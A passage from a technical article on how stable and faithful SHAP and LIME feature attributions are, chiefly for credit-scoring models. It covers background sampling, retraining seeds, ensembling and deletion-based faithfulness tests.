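where $s_i$ is the average share of the total that goes to feature $i$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the divisions more alike. On average, the top $k$ features split a share $\rho$ equally among themselves, and the other features split the rest equally. The central settings are $T=0.4$, $\rho=0.7$, $\kappa=10$ and $k=3$. With 16 features, the square root of this expression is 0.155.

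These yardsticks are not significance tests. Hwang and colleagues chose $q$, $\rho$ and $\kappa$ to resemble the variation they had observed, so the yardsticks depend partly on the data they are used to assess. They are also averages, whereas a significance test would use a threshold that the null model rarely exceeds. The top-3 yardstick for German Credit is 0.298, about what the Mallows model gives at $q=0.3$. At that setting, two rankings from the null model have different top-three sets about 57 per cent of the time, and any such difference exceeds the yardstick.

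### How often the reasons changed

For the FT-Transformer with random background rows, the Euclidean distance exceeded its threshold in about 0 per cent of comparisons, while the top-3 distance exceeded its own in 24 to 49 per cent, depending on the dataset. Hwang and colleagues call this contrast an "illusion of stability" because someone who measured only the Euclidean distance would miss the changes in the top-3 list.

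The two thresholds are not equally strict, however. No top-3 distance lies between 0 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.298 counts every change in the top-three set. The 49 per cent, which comes from Give Me Some Credit, simply means that almost half of the pairs of runs had different sets. This is a useful figure that doesn't depend on the null model. The Euclidean threshold is much harder to exceed, as one German Credit applicant illustrates. The model gave this applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk, and five runs of SHAP gave these results:

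| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

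No two runs had the same top three features. Even if two runs fell at opposite ends of all six ranges, their Euclidean distance over these features would be 0.138, which is below the central threshold of 0.155 but above the threshold of about 0.125 under the study's strictest settings.

This applicant is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues calculated how often the Mallows model would produce five rankings that disagree at least as much as an applicant's own five. It would do so 0.2 per cent of the time for this applicant and 68 per cent of the time for the median German Credit applicant. They also define a stable core as the features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs. The median applicant had three such features, and this applicant had none.

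The leading feature changed much more often on Give Me Some Credit than on the two small datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Among the borrowers whose leading feature changed across the five runs, an average of 6.3 of the ten pairs of runs disagreed. Four pairs disagree when one run has a different leading feature from the other four, and six disagree when the runs split three to two, so the typical case was closer to an even split than to one odd run. Someone who ran SHAP once for such a borrower could easily have reported a different main reason.

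With many features, the lists varied even more. Hwang and colleagues tested two neural networks on 84 heart patients with 278 features each, and limited each explanation to ten features. The top-three sets differed in 78 to 84 per cent of the pairs of runs. The lists of ten had an average Jaccard index of about 0.35, so two lists typically shared roughly five features. Kernel SHAP could evaluate only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so both background rows and subset sampling may have contributed to the variation.

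### Whether swaps between near-tied features matter

One objection is that many of these changes are harmless. If two features contribute almost equally, their order is arbitrary and either list describes the model about equally well.

Some of the evidence supports this. In German Credit, one feature usually dominates and the next few have nearly equal attributions. The FT-Transformer's top-two sets differed in 14.3 per cent of comparisons and its top-five sets in 45.7 per cent, averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows. Near ties lower in the ranking would produce this pattern. In Diabetes, the features ranked third to fifth are nearly tied on average.

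The objection is weaker for Give Me Some Credit. Swaps between third and fourth place cannot change the leading feature or the top two, and the top-two sets differed in 52.6 per cent of pairs. A near tie also cannot explain why one German Credit applicant's attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. But the first few features may also be nearly tied for many borrowers. The study reports average attributions rather than the gaps between neighbouring features for each person, so it doesn't establish what proportion of the changes were swaps between nearly equal features.

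A near tie can also matter to the applicant who receives the explanation. They may start saving if they read that their savings were too low, or ask for a smaller loan if they read that the loan was too large. If both features matter about equally, the lender can name both, even if the list then has more than three features.

Reporting how often each feature reaches the top three would reveal such cases, but five runs give only a rough estimate. A feature that reaches the top three in 70 per cent of all possible runs would qualify for the stable core 53 per cent of the time.

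### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The attributions for uncertain predictions changed more in absolute terms. The feature rankings for confident predictions still changed, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they varied at least as much as those for uncertain predictions for several types of model.

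This can happen because the attributions may be smaller for confident predictions. Suppose two features have attributions of 0.20 and 0.15, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.02. A run ranks them in the wrong order about 4 per cent of the time. If the attributions shrink to a tenth of their size but the standard deviation of the errors shrinks only to a quarter, the wrong order appears in about 24 per cent of runs.

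Completeness might make attributions small on a dataset where most borrowers repay. A confident prediction of repayment is close to the average prediction, so its attributions must add up to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues mention flat attributions as a possible explanation but do not test whether the imbalance between good and bad payers causes them.

### Retraining compared with rerunning

On German Credit and Diabetes, changing the model seed generally altered explanations more than changing the explainer seed did. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, the explainer seed had the larger effect. A plausible reason is that models trained on more data resemble one another more closely, while 100 background rows are a small sample however large the dataset is.

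The fixed background size also contributes slightly to this pattern. In Diabetes, the 100 background rows are almost a third of the 313 training records, so two random backgrounds share about 32 rows. This overlap lowers the sampling error by about 17 per cent compared with a very large dataset. Some models were exceptions to the pattern, and four datasets that differ in many ways are not enough to establish that dataset size is the cause. A tester should therefore vary both seeds rather than infer the main source of variation from the number of records.

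### Why k-means is stable but answers a different question

For large problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using as the background either a single reference value or a k-means summary, which divides the data into groups and represents each by its centre. In Hwang and colleagues' study, k-means backgrounds gave much more consistent explanations than random rows. But in many configurations on the Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit datasets, they were further from the explanations computed with the full training set as background.

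A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts a default risk of 0.9 for debts above 10,000 and 0.1 otherwise. Five people in the training data have debts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 40,000, and the applicant owes 20,000.

- **Full background:** the average prediction is 0.26, so debt gets an attribution of 0.90 − 0.26 = 0.64.
- **Two random rows:** the attribution is 0.80 in 60 per cent of runs and 0.40 in the rest. It varies, but its average is 0.64.
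- **One cluster centre:** the average debt is 10,000, for which the model predicts 0.1. The attribution is 0.80 on every run.

The last answer is correct for a comparison with someone who owes 10,000, but not for a comparison with these five people. Replacing people with their average changes the result because the model's prediction for an average person can differ from the average of its predictions for each person. More runs would not reveal this difference, so a lender who uses k-means should compare some explanations with ones computed using a large sample of real rows.

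Conditional Shapley values also measure something different from ordinary Kernel SHAP, because they fill in absent features with values that plausibly go with the known ones, instead of values from unrelated people. On the Diabetes dataset, 83.9 per cent of pairs of runs gave the same set of top three features with this method, compared with 77.0 per cent for ordinary Kernel SHAP. The two methods used different amounts of data and sampling, so the improvement may not come from the conditioning.

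### Using more or better background rows

Several changes make SHAP less random without summarising people into averages. They affect different sources of chance:

| Change | What it makes less random | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| More background rows | Choice of background | Proportionally more predictions |
| Full training set as background | Choice of background, completely | Often too slow except for tree models |
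| Compress-then-explain | Choice of background | Usually seconds of preparation |
| Leverage sampling | Choice of subsets | A different estimator from the standard one |
| Exact TreeSHAP | Choice of subsets, completely | Tree models only |

On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the random background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49 to 19 per cent. With 1,024 subsets, this increase raises the number of predictions needed for one explanation from about 100,000 to about 1.6 million. Using 16 times as many rows should cut the sampling error to about a quarter. In some configurations, however, a moderate increase made agreement worse.

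With the full training set as background, disagreement on Diabetes fell to about zero. On German Credit, the set of top three features still differed in 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the neural networks. The background no longer varied between runs, so the remaining variation must come mainly from the sampling of subsets.

Compress-then-explain chooses background rows more carefully. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) select a small set of real rows whose distribution matches that of the full data as closely as possible. They use kernel thinning, an algorithm that keeps averages over the selected rows close to averages over all rows for a wide class of smooth functions. SHAP then runs as usual on the selected rows.

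Across several explanation methods and five datasets, selecting rows this way reduced the error by 20 to 45 per cent compared with random rows, and the error varied about half as much between repeats. For Kernel SHAP on Give Me Some Credit, the error fell by 39 per cent. Random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to match that. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while Kernel SHAP took 30 minutes to produce about 9,000 explanations on another dataset.

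In Hwang and colleagues' tests on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed in 32.0 per cent of pairs with the method, down from 42.9 per cent. On the small datasets the method did slightly worse than random sampling, with rates of 4.9 per cent on German Credit and 7.3 per cent on Diabetes. One reason may be that Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows. Baniecki and colleagues tested backgrounds about as large as the square root of the dataset, which would be 28 rows for German Credit's training data and 18 for that of Diabetes. Smaller errors in the attributions also do not guarantee a stable ranking when features are nearly tied.

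### Sampling subsets more efficiently

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improves the choice of subsets while keeping the background fixed. Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large subsets most often. For 16 features, its basic sampling rule draws a single feature 16 per cent of the time and a subset of eight only 4 per cent of the time. Leverage sampling first picks a size from 1 to 15 with equal probability, about 7 per cent each, and then picks a random subset of that size. It also evaluates each subset's complement, which contains all the other features, and reweights the results so that the regression still estimates Shapley values.

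The name comes from leverage scores, which measure how much each observation can influence a regression. Calculating these scores normally requires going through all $2^d$ subsets, but Musco and Witter proved that in this regression each subset's score depends only on its size. They also proved that the number of evaluations needed to reach a given regression error grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

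On eight datasets, their method had on average about half the squared error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard software. Halving the squared error reduces the typical error in an attribution by about 29 per cent. With ten evaluations per feature on census data, the mean relative squared error fell from 0.0104 to 0.0042. Each evaluation still requires a prediction for every background row.

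Leverage sampling could reduce the remaining variation on German Credit. It would make no difference on the other three datasets in Hwang and colleagues' main study, because Kernel SHAP already had enough evaluations there to cover every subset.

Another approach is to keep sampling until the ranking is reliable. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes StableSHAP, which aims to find the top features in the correct order with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. It takes extra samples for highly ranked features that are nearly tied. In one example, marital status was so far ahead that its first 100 samples were enough. A related method based on Kernel SHAP gave more stable rankings but sometimes failed to settle the order. Such a failure is still useful because it shows that the features are too close to rank with the samples available.

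### Exact values for tree models

Lenders often use models built from decision trees, and SHAP doesn't need to sample feature subsets for these models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced an algorithm that computes their exact Shapley values in polynomial time, rather than time that doubles with each feature. The values are exact only for the chosen background data. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 random rows as the background, and a different draw can still change the feature ranking.

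The software also offers a path-dependent version that needs no background rows. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went down each. Its attributions are the same on every run, but they can differ from those based on background rows because it estimates the effect of absent features in another way.

Newer algorithms make it practical to use the full training set as background data. The standard software compares every person with every background row, so its running time grows with the product of the two numbers. WOODELF, the algorithm presented in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025), avoids this by recording which splits on the way to each leaf a background row would pass. Many rows have the same pattern, so the algorithm counts them and processes each pattern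 once. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes.

The number of patterns grows quickly with tree depth. WOODELF's preparation time grows roughly as $3^D$ for trees of depth $D$, and it ran out of memory beyond depth 15 on a machine with 50 GB. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the growth to about $2^D$, which extended the range to depth 21. On a large fraud dataset with trees of depth 12, it reduced the calculation time from 58 minutes to less than two.

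A lender with a suitable tree model can therefore remove both the background sampling and the subset sampling. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose explainers even for tree models, so their figures for those models measure avoidable variation. They wanted to treat all models alike and to explain features as people understand them. Software often converts a feature such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for each job. An explainer that replaces these columns independently may query the model about someone with two occupations or none. Exact TreeSHAP on such columns would produce the same attributions on every run, but they could depend partly on these impossible combinations.

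## Explanations of models retrained with different seeds

Computing SHAP values exactly removes the explainer's randomness, but a loan applicant can still get different reasons for a decision after the lender retrains its model with a new seed.

### Two correct explanations that disagree

Suppose a lender records each applicant's salary and the monthly deposits into their bank account. The two have a correlation of 0.98. All features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two training runs produce these models of the probability of repayment:

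- Model A: 0.60 + 0.10 × salary − 0.08 × debts
- Model B: 0.60 + 0.10 × deposits − 0.08 × debts

One applicant has a salary of −1.5, deposits of −1.4 and debts of 1. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its background average, which is 0 here.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | −0.15 | 0 |
| Deposits | 0 | −0.14 |
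| Debts | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Prediction | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The top-two sets have one feature in common out of three in total, a Jaccard index of 1/3, yet both explanations are exact. Correcting the salary on file would change model A's prediction but not model B's. An explainer that gave the same list for both models would be wrong about at least one of them.

The two models are hard to tell apart by accuracy. Moving a weight $w$ from one feature to another changes the predictions with a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the features. This standard deviation is 0.02 here, but it would be 0.14 if salary and deposits were uncorrelated.

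The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different, equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turned the example into a theorem. If two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking of all the features without ties can be faithful to both models. They proved this in four lines and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem nearly restates the problem, so their measurements of how often such reversals occur are more informative.

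Researchers trained 50 gradient-boosted models on breast cancer data and ranked features by average absolute SHAP value across many patients. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2 per cent, because one feature was clearly more important. Features therefore swap often only when they are similarly important as well as correlated.

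Each of these seeds also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues held the data fixed, the share of feature pairs with unstable rankings fell from 37 to 23 per cent. Measuring the effect of the model seed alone therefore requires keeping the data split constant.

### Early evidence from text and credit models

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten different seeds and otherwise identical settings. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words or other units differed between seeds. They saw similar patterns with attention weights, gradients and LIME, although some of LIME's variation may come from its own sampling.

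Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, controlled the explainer more carefully by calculating Shapley values with the same background rows and sampled subsets for every model, so two models that behaved identically would get identical explanations. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their seed. They also took the best 36 of 1,224 models that varied in design, settings and the random part of the data they were fitted to. The table shows how often two models from the same group had conflicting explanations for the same person.

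| | Credit cards | Give Me Some Credit | Driver insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three differ, new seed only | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Top three differ, various designs | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| A top-five feature changes sign, new seed only | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| A top-five feature changes sign, various designs | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |

Brunet and colleagues counted two lists as different if a shared feature had opposite signs. Even so, their figure of 35.6 per cent for Give Me Some Credit is lower than the 49 per cent that Hwang and colleagues found by rerunning SHAP on one fixed model. The two studies used different networks, however.

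The predictions varied much less than the explanations. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models reached different decisions for 4 to 13 per cent of people. Disagreement over a person's prediction did not reliably indicate that their explanation was unstable. The correlation between prediction uncertainty and agreement of the explanations was close to zero on two of the datasets, and between −0.34 and −0.58 on Give Me Some Credit. A lender therefore can't find the people with unstable explanations by looking only at predictions.

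### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A single seed usually controls several kinds of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated them in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training pools of 100 neural networks. They varied only the starting weights in one pool, only the order of the training data in another, and only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, in a third. In a fourth pool, they varied all three. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000 networks.

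Three datasets were tables: acoustic features of spoken letters (ISOLET), small images of handwritten digits stored as 64 numbers, and artificial waveforms. For these they used networks with two hidden layers. For the photographs in CIFAR-10 and the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, they used a 20-layer convolutional network. These are the mean accuracies and standard deviations, in per cent, for a batch size of 32:

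| What varied | ISOLET | Digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

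From each pool they kept the Rashomon set, the models whose accuracy came within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best one, and tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then measured three things:

- the number of models in the set
- ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set predict different classes
- the share of top-k features that two models have in common, counting only cases where both predict the same class

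For the last measure, k was 5, 10, 20 or 25 per cent of the features. The attributions came from four methods, none of them LIME or SHAP. Each method starts from a network's gradients, passes relevance back through its layers or covers up parts of the input.

On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally gave the smallest Rashomon sets, the highest ambiguity and the lowest overlap between attributions. Varying everything at once gave much the same results. Models that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more, in both their predictions and their attributions. The difference in set size strengthens the ambiguity result, because adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, yet the larger sets from data order and dropout were less ambiguous.

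The models gave weight to different features even when they predicted the same class. The overlap measure covers only such cases, so different predictions can't explain the differences in attributions.

On the images, the source of randomness made little difference to the explanations. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting point, but they used different types of network for images and tables, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the network type from that of the data. They also suggest that chance overlap is higher on CIFAR-10 because its top 10 per cent contains about 307 values, but two random selections of 10 per cent share 10 per cent of their members on average, whether there are 20 features or 3,000.

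Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 reached about 50 per cent, meaning that for about half the photographs, the models in a large set did not all predict the same class. Any two models must disagree on fewer than half, because each is wrong on only about 14 per cent.

The comparison is also limited because every network in the data-order and dropout pools began from the same starting weights, those for seed 0. Data order might matter more or less with other starting weights. Repeating these pools with several sets of starting weights would show whether the ranking of the three sources holds generally.

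### Signal and noise in word relevance

A tester with 100 explanations of one text needs a way to summarise how much they agree. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert examined their group's earlier proposal to use the signal-to-noise ratio from engineering.

They trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate, among which the best and the worst did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all 100 put in the same class. Each explanation gives every word a relevance score. If $a_{s,w}$ is the score of word $w$ under seed $s$, then

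$$\text{signal}=\operatorname{Var}_w\bigl(\operatorname{mean}_s a_{s,w}\bigr),\qquad \text{noise}=\operatorname{mean}_w\bigl(\operatorname{Var}_s a_{s,w}\bigr)$$

The signal is large if some words are much more relevant than others on average. The noise is large if the same word's relevance changes from seed to seed. Their ratio can miss a complete change in the ranking, as these invented scores for a four-word text show:

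| Word | Text 1, seed 1 | Text 1, seed 2 | Text 2, seed 1 | Text 2, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In both texts the average scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the signal is 1.25. Every score lies 2 away from its word's average, so the noise is 4 and the ratio is 0.31. But the two seeds give the same word ranking for text 1, while for text 2 even the most relevant word differs.

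Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend correlating each explanation with the average explanation. The correlation is 1 for both seeds in text 1 and 0.49 for both in text 2. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores a shift that affects all words equally. In text 1, the fourth word's score falls from 5 to 1 without lowering the correlation. For individual texts, they add box plots of each word's scores to show which words vary. The noise figure can't show this because it averages over words.

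The ratio is also biased upwards, because chance differences in the averages count as signal. If the scores were pure noise, the expected signal from $m$ seeds would be the noise divided by $m$, so the ratio would be about 0.5 with two seeds and 0.01 with 100, instead of 0. To avoid this bias in the correlation, Bogaert and colleagues compute the average from 90 per cent of the seeds and compare it with the remaining 10 per cent, in rotation.

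The study compared training all the weights of the language model with freezing them and training only the final classifier. The frozen version gave much more stable explanations. For a text of 51 words, its lists of the seven highest-ranked words contained only 10 different words across all 100 seeds, while the lists from the fully trained version together included most of the words in the text. The detailed results cover only one short and one long text, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence for a general rule.

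### One decision or a general pattern

People disagree about whether these differences are a fault in the explanation. On one view, the person affected is owed an explanation only of the model that made the decision. If the lender used model A, then the applicant's salary lowered the score and their deposits did not. How model B would have scored the applicant is as irrelevant as what a different loan officer would have decided.

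The opposing view is that a reason that depends on the seed is arbitrary, because nobody had grounds for choosing that seed. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, treat differences between equally good models as a form of arbitrariness in the decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that a tree-based model and a linear model can classify someone identically but leave them with different ways to change the outcome.

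The first view is better for explaining a single decision. Applicants who want to find an error in their file need to know which entries the deployed model used, and an average over other models could point them to the wrong entry. The arbitrariness of the reason is still worth disclosing, but it is a criticism of how the lender chose its model and doesn't make the explanation false.

Advice about a future application is different, because the lender may have retrained the model by then. Someone who raises their salary but not their deposits would gain nothing if the lender had switched to model B. Brunet and colleagues point out that without a guarantee of how long a model will stay in use, its explanations may have little value or even do harm.

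Scientific conclusions need agreement across models. A researcher who asks which measurements are related to a disease uses a trained network only as a means to learn about patients. *But Are You Sure?* warns that the explanation of a single model may reveal little about the process that the model approximates. Retraining is a useful check, but agreement is not sufficient, since all the models could rely on the same flaw in the data.

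### Averaging over models

If several models share the same background data, the average of their Shapley values is exactly the Shapley values of a combined model that averages their predictions. A lender that deploys the combined model can therefore give averaged reasons that are faithful to it. If the lender deploys only one of the models, the averaged reasons still describe the combined model, which the lender didn't use to make its decisions.

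Averaging models A and B gives the applicant −0.075 for salary, −0.07 for deposits and −0.08 for debts. Debts are now the main reason, although they came second in both models. Adding salary and deposits gives −0.145 for income, which puts debts back in second place. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting such group totals when features are closely related, but the applicant can't tell from the total which record to check.

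Averaging over models generally brings explanations closer together. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that explanations agreed more between ensembles than between single models. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, single models ranked pairs of correlated features inconsistently in 16 to 19 per cent of cases, while averages over 25 models did so in 3 to 4 per cent. Resampling the SHAP calculation for one model didn't help, because the disagreement came from training.

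The main cost is the number of models. To put two features in the right order 95 per cent of the time, the average needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the features' average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which requires 120 models. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless report no reversals at all with 50. They had only 50 models to draw from, so two averages over 50 different models would necessarily have been the same average.

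They also propose a test for deciding when a single model's ranking is safe to use. It divides the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error and treats their order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. Passing the test shows that the features differ in average importance, but individual models can still disagree on their order. By their formula, a pair that just passes with 25 models is in the opposite order in about 35 per cent of individual models. The test therefore suits a lender that reports average importance across models, but not one that reports reasons from a single model.

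### Reporting only what good models share

A more cautious approach is to report one feature as more important than another only if every good model ranks them that way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a 2023 proposal of this kind, called a consensus partial order because it leaves some pairs of features unranked.

Debts is the only feature in the top two for both models A and B. Reporting only that feature would tell the applicant nothing about their low income, which counted against them in both models under different names. Grouping related features before looking for agreement avoids this omission.

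Strict agreement also becomes harder to reach as the number of models grows. If each model's list has an independent 95 per cent chance of including a feature, the chance that all 100 lists include it is 0.6 per cent. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting how often each feature reaches the top-k set, which lets readers choose their own cut-off. They also recommend treating cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain instead of giving them a single unqualified explanation.

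### Constraining the training

Lenders can also try to make training produce similar models every time. For instance, a ridge penalty on the coefficients would split the weight about equally between salary and deposits, so every run would give each a coefficient of about 0.05. The explanations would then agree, but the agreement would come from the penalty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that, in general, a regulariser may select one model even though the observations don't identify it as the true one. Using the penalty is acceptable when the aim is to explain the lender's decisions consistently, but the equal coefficients are not evidence that salary and deposits matter equally to repayment.

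Madhyastha and Jain averaged a network's weights after every batch and restarted training from the average after every pass through the data. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72 per cent on average and made explanations more similar. Accuracy often rose slightly, but on diabetes records it fell from 87.4 to 85.9 per cent for one type of network.

Stable outputs do not guarantee stable explanations. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, tuned decision trees for 127 software-engineering problems. After tuning, the number of test cases on which repeated runs agreed rose from 364 to 1,740 of 12,700, and the recommendations improved, but the trees differed from one another as much as before.

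A more ambitious approach builds the explanation into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a Guide Labs language model that passes its predictions through a fixed library of labelled concepts. Every training run uses the same concepts, the same way of representing missing words and the same rule for adding up contributions. Explanations from two runs therefore use the same terms but can still weight them differently. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its explanations depend on more than 33,000 concept labels that someone has to create and check, work that few lenders could justify for a table with 20 columns.

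## Removing the important features to see whether the prediction changes

A lender that has settled on one trained model and one explainer still needs to know whether the listed features are the ones the model uses. The local R-squared helps only if the explainer fits a surrogate. A more direct test, which works for any feature attribution, is to remove the top-ranked features, run the model again and see how far the prediction moves. Removing a feature means replacing its value with something else, such as the feature's mean, zero, random noise or, in a photograph, a blur.

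### A deletion curve for the loan applicant

The refused applicant from the first section had a default risk of 0.70 (a repayment probability of 0.30). A deletion curve removes the features in order of their Shapley values: loan size, then savings, then payment history, which counted in the applicant's favour. Removing a feature here means averaging over the background data, as SHAP does.

| Features removed | Predicted risk |
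|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Loan size | 0.38 |
| Loan size and savings | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.40 |

The deletion score is the area under this curve, or more simply the average of the risks after each removal. Here it is 0.36. A lower score is better, because removing the features responsible for a high risk should reduce the risk quickly. The six possible removal orders score between 0.36 and 0.58, and SHAP's order has the lowest score.

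An insertion curve instead starts with every feature replaced and restores the most important ones first. The risk goes from 0.40 to 0.60, 0.75 and finally 0.70, which gives an insertion score of 0.68. A higher score is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures common in research on text models, apply this test to a fixed-length list of features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the listed features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. A good list has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the list contains only loan size, comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32 and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

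### Infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the features. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues also tests the numbers:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\Phi-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $f$ is the model, and $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. $\Phi$ holds the attributions per unit of change, so $I^\top\Phi$ is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the bracket is the actual change in output, and a perfect score is zero.

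Shapley values already express whole contributions, so the predicted change is the sum of the values of the removed features. For loan size, the predicted change in repayment probability is 0.24 and the actual change is 0.32, which gives a squared error of 0.0064. The table averages these errors for the Shapley values and for occlusion, an alternative explanation that reports the effect of removing each feature alone (−0.32 for loan size, −0.25 for savings and +0.05 for payment history).

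| Explanation | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.0058 | 0.0016 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.0146 |

Occlusion scores best on the first test by construction, but another method beats it on the second. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that occlusion is optimal when the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient when the changes are tiny, and Shapley values when the tester removes random subsets weighted by the Shapley formula. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best.

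Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better, so anyone comparing scores has to read the formulas first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reverses the sign of infidelity so that higher is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, count how often deletion flips the predicted class, so a higher deletion score is better.

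### An audit of SHAP and LIME in Madagascar

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested explanations of models that predict chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. Each of their 253 records had 83 features, including rainfall, rice production and market prices, and was labelled with one of four classes of severity. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, and used SHAP and LIME to explain the models' predictions for 30 test records.

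For each record they replaced the top $k$ features with their means and calculated

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered record and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fidelity score averages $F_k$ over removals of 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features.

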